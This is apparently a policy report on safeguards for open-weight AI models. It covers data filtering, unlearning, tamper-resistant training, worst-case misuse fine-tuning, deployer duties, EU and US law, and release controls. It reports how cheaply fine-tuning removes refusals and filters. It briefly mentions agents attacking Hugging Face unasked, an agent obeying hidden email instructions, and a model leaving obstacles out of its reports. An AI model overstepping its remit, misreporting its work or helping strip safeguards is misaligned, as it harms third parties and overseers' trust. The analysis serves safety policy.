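O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would now cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

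Getting that data may be the harder part. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and they were designed to leave out truly dangerous material. But only one skilled person would have to assemble the data, because that person could then share the retrained model, as others share models with their refusals removed.

Experiments suggest that filtering training data weakens the targeted capability more in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the related biology. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing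 whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing thirtyfold. Both effects grew with the size of the model.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, which learn from protein sequences rather than text. When they removed viral proteins from the training data, predictions about viruses worsened more in larger models. They also cite a similar result by Roland and colleagues for language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But restoring the largest protein model's performance on viral sequences took only $47 to $79 of computing. This is worrying because developers usually release specialised biology models with open weights. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that filtered biology models may retain harmful knowledge in their inner layers, and that common techniques can recover it.

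The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through a filter, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. The models in these experiments are too small to show whether this happens in frontier models.

### Why filtering seemed to fail in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is much larger than any of these models, and filtering had no visible effect on it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology, but it did about as well.

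The most likely explanation is that removing half the data is not enough. If a fact appears in 40 documents, about 20 remain for the model to learn it from, while the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* is meant to remove them all. A large model may also need fewer examples than a small one to learn the same fact.

The comparison is weak evidence against filtering because it involved two different models rather than one model trained with and without filtering. If o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filter, which seems quite possible, the comparison provides no evidence about how well that filter worked. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter, but say that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

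An experiment at Anthropic had a result between these extremes. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and left its useful abilities intact. On questions with four choices, for example, a model that had scored 40% would drop to 35%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. The effectiveness of filtering therefore varies, and a developer's statement that it "filtered the data" is poor evidence of how much the model knows.

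### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer that has already trained its model can't filter the data without starting again. Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge afterwards. One common method, RMU, adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖h(x) − r‖² + α‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is text on the dangerous subject and y is harmless text. The model's internal activity is h after the change and h₀ before it, and r is a random pattern. The first term pushes the model's processing of dangerous text towards noise. The second term, weighted by α, keeps its processing of harmless text as it was.

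Tamper-resistant training also prepares the model for an attacker. In outline, the developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how much dangerous ability D comes back, and changes the original weights θ so that less comes back next time. If A(θ) is the weights after the simulated attack and H(θ) is the model's errors on harmless tasks, the developer tries to minimise D(A(θ)) + βH(θ) over many attacks, where β sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

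Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. One reason is that the defences are trained against a narrow range of simulated attacks, so an outsider can try something different, and a change of settings may be enough. The methods also tend to leave much of the knowledge in the model but make it harder to reach, so a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. Methods that resist longer often damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences. For each model, they found at least one highly effective way to undo its refusals.

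Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a form of unlearning during the model's initial training. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them in an extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

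| Safeguard | Largest model tested | Fine-tuning that restored the ability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering medical documents | 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| The same filter, then RMU | 1 billion | 0.15 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| The same filter, with suppression throughout training | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing | Maiwald and colleagues |
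| Filtering biothreat documents | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens, or under $100 of computing | O'Brien and colleagues, with the cost from Maiwald and colleagues |

Suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo in the largest model and three times as hard in the smallest. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, and a single modern chip could train a model of this size on it within minutes.

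One document filter gave way after 100,000 tokens, while another lasted for hundreds of millions. Much of the difference probably comes from how they were tested. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next words of medical papers, which a model can get better at by picking up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked the model for particular facts. The subjects and model sizes also differed. A developer who reports how many tokens a safeguard withstood should therefore also report what the attacker had gained by then.

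### Testing the worst case before release

An attacker can undo any of these safeguards with enough effort, so a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss by training the model for misuse. For that test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

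The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material that experts had helped prepare, and another on hacking challenges. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

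On OpenAI's four biology tests, the hostile version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal. The hacking version scored below o3, and on simulated networks no model succeeded without hints. OpenAI reasoned that if even a determined attacker could not make gpt-oss much more capable than a model below the threshold, releasing it would add little danger.

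This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, since refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. It is not a true upper limit, though. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was limited, their tools were fairly simple, and restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made the model more dangerous.

The result also becomes less reassuring with time, because attackers will get better tools and training methods to use with the published weights. More capable future models are a larger problem. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. By mid-2026, CAISI considered the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a much later model than o3. A developer that repeated OpenAI's test on a model that strong might find it above the threshold. That finding would be a reason not to publish the weights, but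 the test would not provide a safeguard that made publishing them safe.

OpenAI gave weight to the fact that other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. But Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could take open models past a danger threshold. So they recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as how it compares with existing models.

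When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for misuse. RAND's later review suggests that thorough testing of open models is still rare. Such testing requires skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which a smaller developer may not have. The medical software firm could not do it at all, but wouldn't need to if the original developer had tested the model well and published the results.

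### Who pays and who loses

The original developer has to pay for filtering and do it before training. Everyone downstream then gets the protection free, without needing to know about it. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but Casper and colleagues note that a developer may learn that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to train the model again.

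Filtering also makes the model somewhat less useful, because a filter strict enough to remove most dangerous biology will also remove some harmless biology. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing medical knowledge made their models worse at biology too, though by much less, and barely affected unrelated subjects. An infectious-disease clinic or a vaccine laboratory might find such a model frustrating, because the knowledge it wants is close to what the filter removes.

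A laboratory with a legitimate need could restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning, at about the same cost as an attacker, if it had the staff and the data. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest instead giving the public a filtered version and vetted users a full one. This resembles what Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, except that Anthropic relies on classifiers. An open-weight developer could publish the filtered weights and keep the full version on its own servers.

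*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods could also be used for political censorship, to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions from a model. A more durable filter would be more useful to a censor. Users could also find it hard to tell whether a subject was removed for safety or political reasons. Developers could reduce this worry by publishing which subjects they remove and how they define them, even if they keep the removed documents private.

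### Why hacking resists filtering

Hacking relies heavily on skills that developers want their models to have. To attack a program, a model has to read code, find mistakes in it and keep working through a long task. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that does all three well.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved the model only slightly, and most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. A model that got better at long tasks of any kind would presumably get better at hacking too. Kimi K3.1 Pro provides similar evidence, because it still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from it.

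Defenders also need much of the knowledge that a filter would target. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that developers should build offensive skill into AI systems so that defenders can find weaknesses first. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes labeling hazardous sentences in the training data instead of removing them, but this method also has trouble separating the two uses. For biology, general text alone was enough to preserve the model's other abilities, but for hacking the researchers had to add over 4,000 security documents. Without them, the model would tend to refuse legitimate questions, because harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind.

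### When a rival has no safeguards

An attacker can avoid a filter by downloading an equally capable model from a developer that doesn't use one. A filter therefore protects most while its developer has the best open-weight model, because switching to a rival then means accepting a weaker one. Several companies release strong open models within months of one another, so this protection may not last long. It would last longer if all the leading open developers filtered the same subjects, but each has a reason to let the others go first. The developer that filters bears the cost and may lose customers in biology, while any rival that doesn't filter can cancel much of the benefit.

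A rival's unfiltered model does less to undermine filtering when people aren't looking for a dangerous model. If a clinic fine-tunes a filtered model and weakens its refusals, the model will still contain little information about making pathogens, so a patient or stranger can't easily get that information from it. This protection covers only the subjects the developer filtered. If the developer removed virology but left in the chemistry of illegal drugs, the clinic's model could start answering questions about making those drugs.

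## Whether deployers need their own expertise and legal duties

Filters and model-level safeguards can protect deployers who know nothing about AI safety. But every customer gets much the same safeguards, and a model that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another. People disagree about whether the hospital or the developer should employ someone to spot the danger, and about who should be legally responsible if nobody spots it.

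### The case for expertise where the model runs

Those who want expertise spread among deployers argue that safety depends on how and where people use a system, which the developer can't see, so there must be competent people wherever the system runs. They call the opposing view the factory-gate fallacy, the belief that a developer can finish making a model safe before releasing it, much as a factory inspects a toaster before shipping it.

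The argument draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents in complex systems come mainly from interactions between parts rather than from a single broken part. Many of those interactions arise only once the system is in use. A developer also trains one model for a huge variety of uses and has to compromise between them.

A deployer that starts carefully can also become less careful. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how organisations drift towards danger under pressure to save money and effort. For example, a hospital might introduce an AI tool with a rule that a nurse checks every result. During a busy winter the nurses check only the surprising results, and by spring hardly anyone checks, though nobody decided to abandon the rule. The developer can't tell that this has happened, because it receives the same kind of requests throughout.

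Supporters also cite industries such as banking and nuclear power, where operators need their own safety staff. In cloud computing, the provider secures the infrastructure and customers secure what they put on it. A customer who pays someone else to manage a risk is still accountable for it.

They add that deployers share models and suppliers, so a large failure could spread between them as it does between banks in a financial crisis. This seems to support the opposite conclusion at least as well, because if 300 hospitals use the same faulty model, repairing it helps all of them at once.

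### The case for keeping specialists with developers

Some safety research requires a model's weights, copies saved partway through training and a lot of computing power, and frontier developers have most of these. A developer that hosts its model can also see attacks on all its customers and use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. It can also spread the cost of a safeguard over everyone who uses the model.

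An additional skilled specialist would plausibly do more good at a developer whose model thousands of firms use than at one of those firms. Hardly anyone argues that deployers need no expertise at all.

How much that matters depends on how scarce specialists are. Supporters of distribution think the real shortage is of paid jobs, because training programmes turn away most applicants. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, accepts roughly 4–7% of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.5%. These figures show that many people want to do the work. They are weaker evidence that many of them could do it, since one person can apply to several programmes and a rejected applicant may not be ready to check a hospital's software.

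Even the optimists accept that organisations using AI may outnumber specialists by a hundred to one or more. They would start with organisations whose products reach hundreds of thousands of people a year, so the fifteen-person medical software firm would probably still have no specialist.

### A triage tool and a request about a pathogen

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. At most hospitals, nurses measure blood pressure as soon as a patient arrives, but at this one they often do it an hour later. The tool may therefore treat missing readings as a sign that the patient is well. The same tool would be safer in a hospital that records readings promptly, so its safety depends on the hospital's practices in this case.

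The developer probably can't see the problem. It might notice that many readings are missing, but only the hospital knows which patients got worse in the waiting room. Access to the model's internals would help little, because comparing the tool's rankings with what happened to patients would expose the fault more directly. Comparing customers would help only if several hospitals reported similar errors. The developer could write one good testing procedure for every hospital, but each hospital would have to run it on its own records.

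A hospital may not need to employ its own AI specialist, because a regional health authority could test the tool for twenty hospitals, or the hospital could hire an outside assessor. But it does need somebody who knows how its staff use the tool and has the authority to switch it off. The argument for distribution is strong for local knowledge and authority, but weaker for technical skill, which organisations can share.

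Context matters less when someone asks a model to redesign a virus so that it spreads more easily. A vaccine laboratory may have a legitimate reason to ask, and its managers know who their researchers are, but almost no other deployer would ever need the answer. A clinic's IT staff couldn't judge whether a proposed mutation was dangerous. A host might notice that the same person had used several accounts to ask related questions that each looked harmless alone.

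All the developer's advantages matter when the risk is a weapon capable of mass casualties. Only the developer can filter the training data, and one set of classifiers can cover every customer. Relying on deployers would mean relying on the least competent of them, because a single release of a pathogen could start a pandemic. Even supporters of distributing expertise and legal duties to deployers accept that developers' controls have to be the main safeguard against such weapons, since no deployer could undo the harm afterwards.

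If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer see attacks or fix every copy of the model. It can still filter data and test the model before release, so it still has reason to employ specialists. But nobody upstream monitors the model after release, so the deployer's own competence matters more for the triage tool. Publishing the weights does not, however, give the deployer any more expertise in virology.

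### What deployers can do now

The best-known evidence on deployers' capacity is a 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks. More than 670 professionals in 45 countries responded. About 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, meaning rules and oversight for how they use AI. The share was close to 90% among organisations that already used AI and about 30% among those that did not.

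Roughly half of the AI governance professionals worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance teams. They may be good at the job, which includes a lot of law. The other half may not have been technical either, and the survey didn't test whether anyone could find a fault in a model. "Working on AI governance" could mean anything from having a draft policy to having a testing team. An association of privacy professionals is also likely to reach organisations that already employ such people, so the 77% is probably too high for businesses in general.

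The share of companies with a chief AI officer has also grown, from about 11% to 26% in two years, according to an IBM survey. Having one is evidence that someone is accountable, but that person may also have orders to introduce AI as fast as possible.

A 2026 survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, a communications software company, comes closer to measuring what deployers do. Among respondents whose organisations ran AI agents for customer communication, 74% said they had needed to shut one down or return to an earlier version. The figure was 81% among organisations with the most mature governance. Supporters of distribution take this to mean that well-run organisations detect failures that others miss, and have the authority to act on them. That may be right, but these organisations may simply run more agents that can fail. None of these surveys shows how many organisations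 would have caught the drop in refusals that Seth and colleagues produced.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mostly by use, such as credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage.

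Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor the system, keep its logs, make sure that the data they feed it is relevant, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties are close to what the factory-gate argument supports, and a hospital can meet all of them without access to the weights.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A hospital that buys a triage tool and uses it as intended remains a deployer. If its staff instead set up a general chatbot to rank patients, the hospital takes on the duties of a company that makes triage tools, perhaps without realising it.

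Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT or Llama. Someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a change is this significant when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

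Training the medical model in Seth and colleagues' experiment took far less compute than either threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If each of the 8,000 consultations had 1,000 tokens, one pass through them with a model of 3 billion parameters would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold is over 200,000 times as high. Yet this training was enough to weaken the model's refusals. Compute is easy to check, but it is a poor indicator of whether a modification made the model less safe.

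According to the European Commission, a modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its changes and the new training data. The Commission wanted to avoid burdening the many firms that build on existing models, most of which would struggle to meet a frontier developer's obligations. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

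The Act also requires model providers to give downstream firms documents on a model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. But the Commission's list of required information doesn't mention safety test results, and providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that downloads a small open model may therefore receive the least help, even though it has to do the most itself.

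| Situation | Role under the Act | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital uses a triage tool as intended | Deployer of a high-risk system | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs and relevant data | December 2027, or August 2028 if the tool is a safety component of a medical device |
| Hospital uses a general chatbot for triage | Provider of a high-risk system | A provider's full duties | The same dates |
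| Firm fine-tunes a model on a little data | Usually not a model provider | None as a model provider, though its product may be high-risk | The product's dates, if it is high-risk |
| Firm modifies a model with over a third of its original compute | Model provider | Document the modification | Since August 2025 |

In June 2026 the EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems by adopting amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the deadline for most high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, have until August 2030. The EU postponed the deadlines mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, so companies could not have known how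 to show that they complied.

The amendments also softened the requirement, in force since February 2025, that providers and deployers "ensure" their staff understand AI well enough. The new wording instead has the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" this. Cooley thinks the underlying obligation remains but organisations will have less to prove. For now, the Act puts little legal pressure on a European hospital to find out whether its triage tool works.

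### American proposals on liability

The EU has no liability law written for AI, although its revised product liability rules cover software. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses renewed calls for such a law with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. The AI Act lists precautions in advance, whereas a liability rule lets those it covers decide how to prevent harm and makes them pay if it occurs.

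Several American proposals take the second approach and aim it at developers. The most ambitious is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Department could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until the middle of 2028.

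The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to be the kind of case the sponsors have in mind. Nobody had asked the agents to do it, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so there would be no argument about which company was responsible.

The rule would be harder to apply to a clinic whose agent follows hidden text in an email and sends a patient's record to a stranger. Neither the clinic nor the developer intended this, and the patient is arguably a third party. But the developer made a model that was easy to trick, and the clinic let it read outside email and send messages without approval. If the clinic had also fine-tuned the model, there might be a dispute over who its developer was. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026),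 describes requirements for frontier AI, so the bill may not cover small groups that modify models. A criminal who gets help from a model stripped of its safeguards probably wouldn't trigger the rule either, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

Other proposals also focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier draft bill did not directly cover most deployers (PYMNTS, 2026, *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition*). But a bipartisan group of senators wants both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

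### One fix or two thousand

Under a legal principle associated with the scholar Guido Calabresi, the duty to prevent a harm should fall on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider. That party may not be the one most to blame.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 firms deploy the same model, and that a fault in it will cause an average of $10,000 of harm at each. The developer can train the fault out for $2 million. Alternatively, each firm can find and fix it for $4,000. If the developer's fix removes a share s of the harm, and a share p of firms make their own fix, the total costs in dollars are:

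Upstream: 2,000,000 + 2,000 × (1 − s) × 10,000

Downstream: 2,000 × [p × 4,000 + (1 − p) × 10,000]

The table applies this to two faults. One is general, such as GPT-6.2's tendency to leave out obstacles when it reports on its work, and the developer's fix removes 90% of the harm. The other depends on local conditions, as with the late blood pressure readings, and the developer's fix removes only 10%.

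| Fault | Nobody fixes it | Developer fixes it | Every firm fixes it | Half the firms fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $20 million | $4 million | $8 million | $14 million |
| Local | $20 million | $20 million | $8 million | $14 million |

For the general fault, the developer is the least-cost avoider even if every firm would otherwise fix the fault itself. Realistically, many firms would never discover it, which makes relying on them even worse. With fewer than about 667 firms, though, it would be cheaper for each firm to make its own fix. For the local fault, the developer would spend $2 million to prevent $2 million of harm, so the duty belongs with deployers.

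Sometimes both the developer and the deployer should act. After the developer fixes the general fault, firms still face an average of $1,000 of harm each, too little to justify a $4,000 check. But a hospital where the fault would have caused $100,000 of harm still faces $10,000, so it should check as well. This difference is a reason to impose extra duties on high-risk uses, as the EU does, rather than on every deployer. It also fits Varian's finding that a system with several weak points needs a standard of care for each party.

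Responsibility for the loss of refusals in fine-tuning is hard to assign to either the developer or the firm that modifies the model. The developer knows how to test for the loss but can't see what a firm does with downloaded weights, while the firm has the altered model but may not know to test it. A sensible split would require the developer to publish a simple test with the model and the firm to run it before and after fine-tuning. The developer would only have to write the test once, and running it would take little skill. A firm that found a large drop in refusals would still need expert help to repair the model, but it would at least know not to sell it.

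The principle works only if the responsible party can pay. A firm with $500,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $50 million claim than from a $500,000 one, so liability alone gives it too little reason to take care. A developer outside the country may be out of a court's reach.

### Paperwork, incumbents and open release

A legal duty may produce documents instead of skill. American states have begun to require school districts to adopt AI policies, often without specifying what an adequate policy contains. Tennessee's association of school boards publishes a model policy, which a district can adopt without having anyone who could test a chatbot. The hospital in the triage example could name someone with a day's training as its overseer under Article 26. This is a good reason to require a particular test or record of results that an inspector can check, and to fund shared assessors who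 can help. The case for dropping the duty is weaker, because many organisations would then have neither the policy nor the skill.

Compliance also tends to take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A programme that costs $200,000 a year would take 10% of revenue at a firm that earns $2 million, but 0.02% at one that earns $1 billion. Large AI companies could therefore gain from strict rules even if they have to follow them too. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. Their warnings may still be true, but their commercial interest is a reason to examine the rules they propose.

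The EU requires less paperwork from smaller companies, and the Digital Omnibus extends this relief to somewhat larger firms. But small firms are also the most likely to lack expertise. Some supporters of distribution would instead scale the duty to the number of people affected. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need only a part-time owner with the power to stop it, while one that affects over a million would need independent checks and an internal audit. This is fairer than going by company size, but it ignores how severe the harm could be. A small hospital's triage tool might rank only 300 patients a week, but any of its mistakes could be fatal.

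Liability for developers could also discourage them from releasing open weights. A developer that publishes a model can't monitor its use, withdraw it or charge for the risk. If one in a million of gpt-oss-120b's roughly 3 million monthly downloads led to $10 million of harm for which OpenAI was liable, the model would cost it about $30 million a month and bring in nothing directly. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that many safety proposals wrongly assume that one company controls everything that happens downstream. Slater adds that open-source developers got California's lawmakers to fix such problems in recent bills without giving up the bills' safety goals.

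Developer liability was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that later state bills dropped liability and focused on transparency. If liability ended the open release of a model that could help start a pandemic, that might be an acceptable result, or even the purpose of the rule. But ending the open release of a small model that summarises patients' notes would remove a useful tool and prevent little harm.

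A new European ban offers a possible compromise, making providers responsible for what people can easily do with their systems but not for everything a skilled person could turn them into. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose. Providers break it if they design a system for that purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

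If lawmakers extended this rule to other dangers, its effect would depend heavily on what counts as a significant change to a model. A free tool can now remove a language model's refusals automatically. If a court considered this a minor change, it would hold developers responsible for models whose refusals had been removed, and few could safely publish a capable model. If the court considered it significant, developers could comply by adding refusals that anyone can remove.

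## What can be done when safeguards do not reach the deployer

Some follower developers publish capable models with hardly any safeguards, and some users remove the safeguards they find. Better filters and refusals can't protect anyone from these people. Everyone else can only delay their access to a dangerous capability, or make it less harmful once they have it.

The expected harm from a capability is roughly the number of people who have it, times the share who try to misuse it, times their chance of success, times the damage when they succeed. Slowing its spread keeps the number of people down for a while. Preparing others reduces the chance of success and the damage, and both can stay low even after everyone has the capability.

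### Releasing weights in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives more people access step by step and checks for problems before each step. The developer might start with government testers, then add security teams, then open a hosted service with filters to the public. Publishing the weights comes last, if at all, because it is the only step the developer can't reverse. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025 over safety concerns, and Z.ai later held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

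Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want a common standard under which developers would publish a model's weights only when they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and tests. How strict the standard is would depend on what counts as evidence. If developers had to prove that a model's safeguards survive tampering, they could not publish any capable model, because no known safeguard does. If they instead had to prove that the model is not dangerous without its safeguards, gpt-oss would probably have passed in 2025, but a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro might not.

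Staged release depends on every capable developer taking part. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though these don't measure that risk.

Holding back a dangerous model delays the risk only until the developer releases it or a rival publishes an equally dangerous one, whichever comes first. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3 for a year from August 2026, it would have delayed the risk by about three months, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and that model was probably at least as good at hacking.

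### Rules at model-hosting platforms

Hugging Face is the obvious place to stop a dangerous model from circulating. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. Its content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. On November 11 another version without safeguards, from the same maker, was still on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other makers' models that were openly advertised for attacks were also still there. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that version.

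The policy is hard to apply because someone can remove a model's refusals without designing it for crime, and security testers also want models without refusals. If Hugging Face judges models by how their makers advertise them, a maker can keep the model and change the description. The policy also lets Hugging Face moderate new kinds of risk case by case, but ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* points out that this clause gives no criteria, so an honest uploader can't tell in advance what the company will allow.

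A ban on one site also fails to stop anyone who already has a copy of the model. Pressure from payment processors led the image-model site Civitai to ban models of real people, but its users downloaded the models and uploaded them again elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to archive them.

Enforcement might delay a determined criminal by days at most. It could do more to keep dangerous models from people who would use one if they came across it but would not go looking. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter.

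Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run those models, so stricter rules could reduce its sales.

### Copying and computing power

Developers of closed models can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each can use, and closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Cloud companies that resell access would have to do the same, and governments could penalise companies that break the rules. These measures don't affect developers who learn from published research or from other open-weight models, and they can't undo copying that has already happened. Nobody has measured how long they would delay a developer. If the accusations against Z.ai and Moonshot are true,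 the delay could be months, but if both companies mostly rely on their own research, it may be very short.

Restrictions on chips work even if a follower copies none of the leading developers' safeguards. Chinese developers could avoid American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. For the rule to work, the data centres' suppliers and operators have to comply, and the US government has to find out who is really renting the chips.

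The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Suppose each new model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out and falls further behind until the next one replaces it. Moving from a release every six months to one a year would increase the developer's average lag from eight months to 11, so the rule would add about three months. The added lag would be smaller if another company published a strong model between those releases.

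The rule does not affect followers outside China or Chinese companies that have enough chips of their own. It also does nothing about models that are already public, because running or fine-tuning a model takes far less computing power than training it. It could make a follower less careful, since safety tests need chips too and a company short of chips may cut those tests first.

### The adaptation buffer

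In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that terrorists could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe but rejects the idea of keeping it from them indefinitely. A novice needs a fixed level of AI capability to attack a power grid, and that level costs less to reach every year, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

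Nuclear controls would have the same problem if building a bomb took less uranium every year. Toner suggests that anyone with a large enough plot of land would eventually come under scrutiny, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could build the best models' skills into ordinary security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. Many of these defences don't involve AI.

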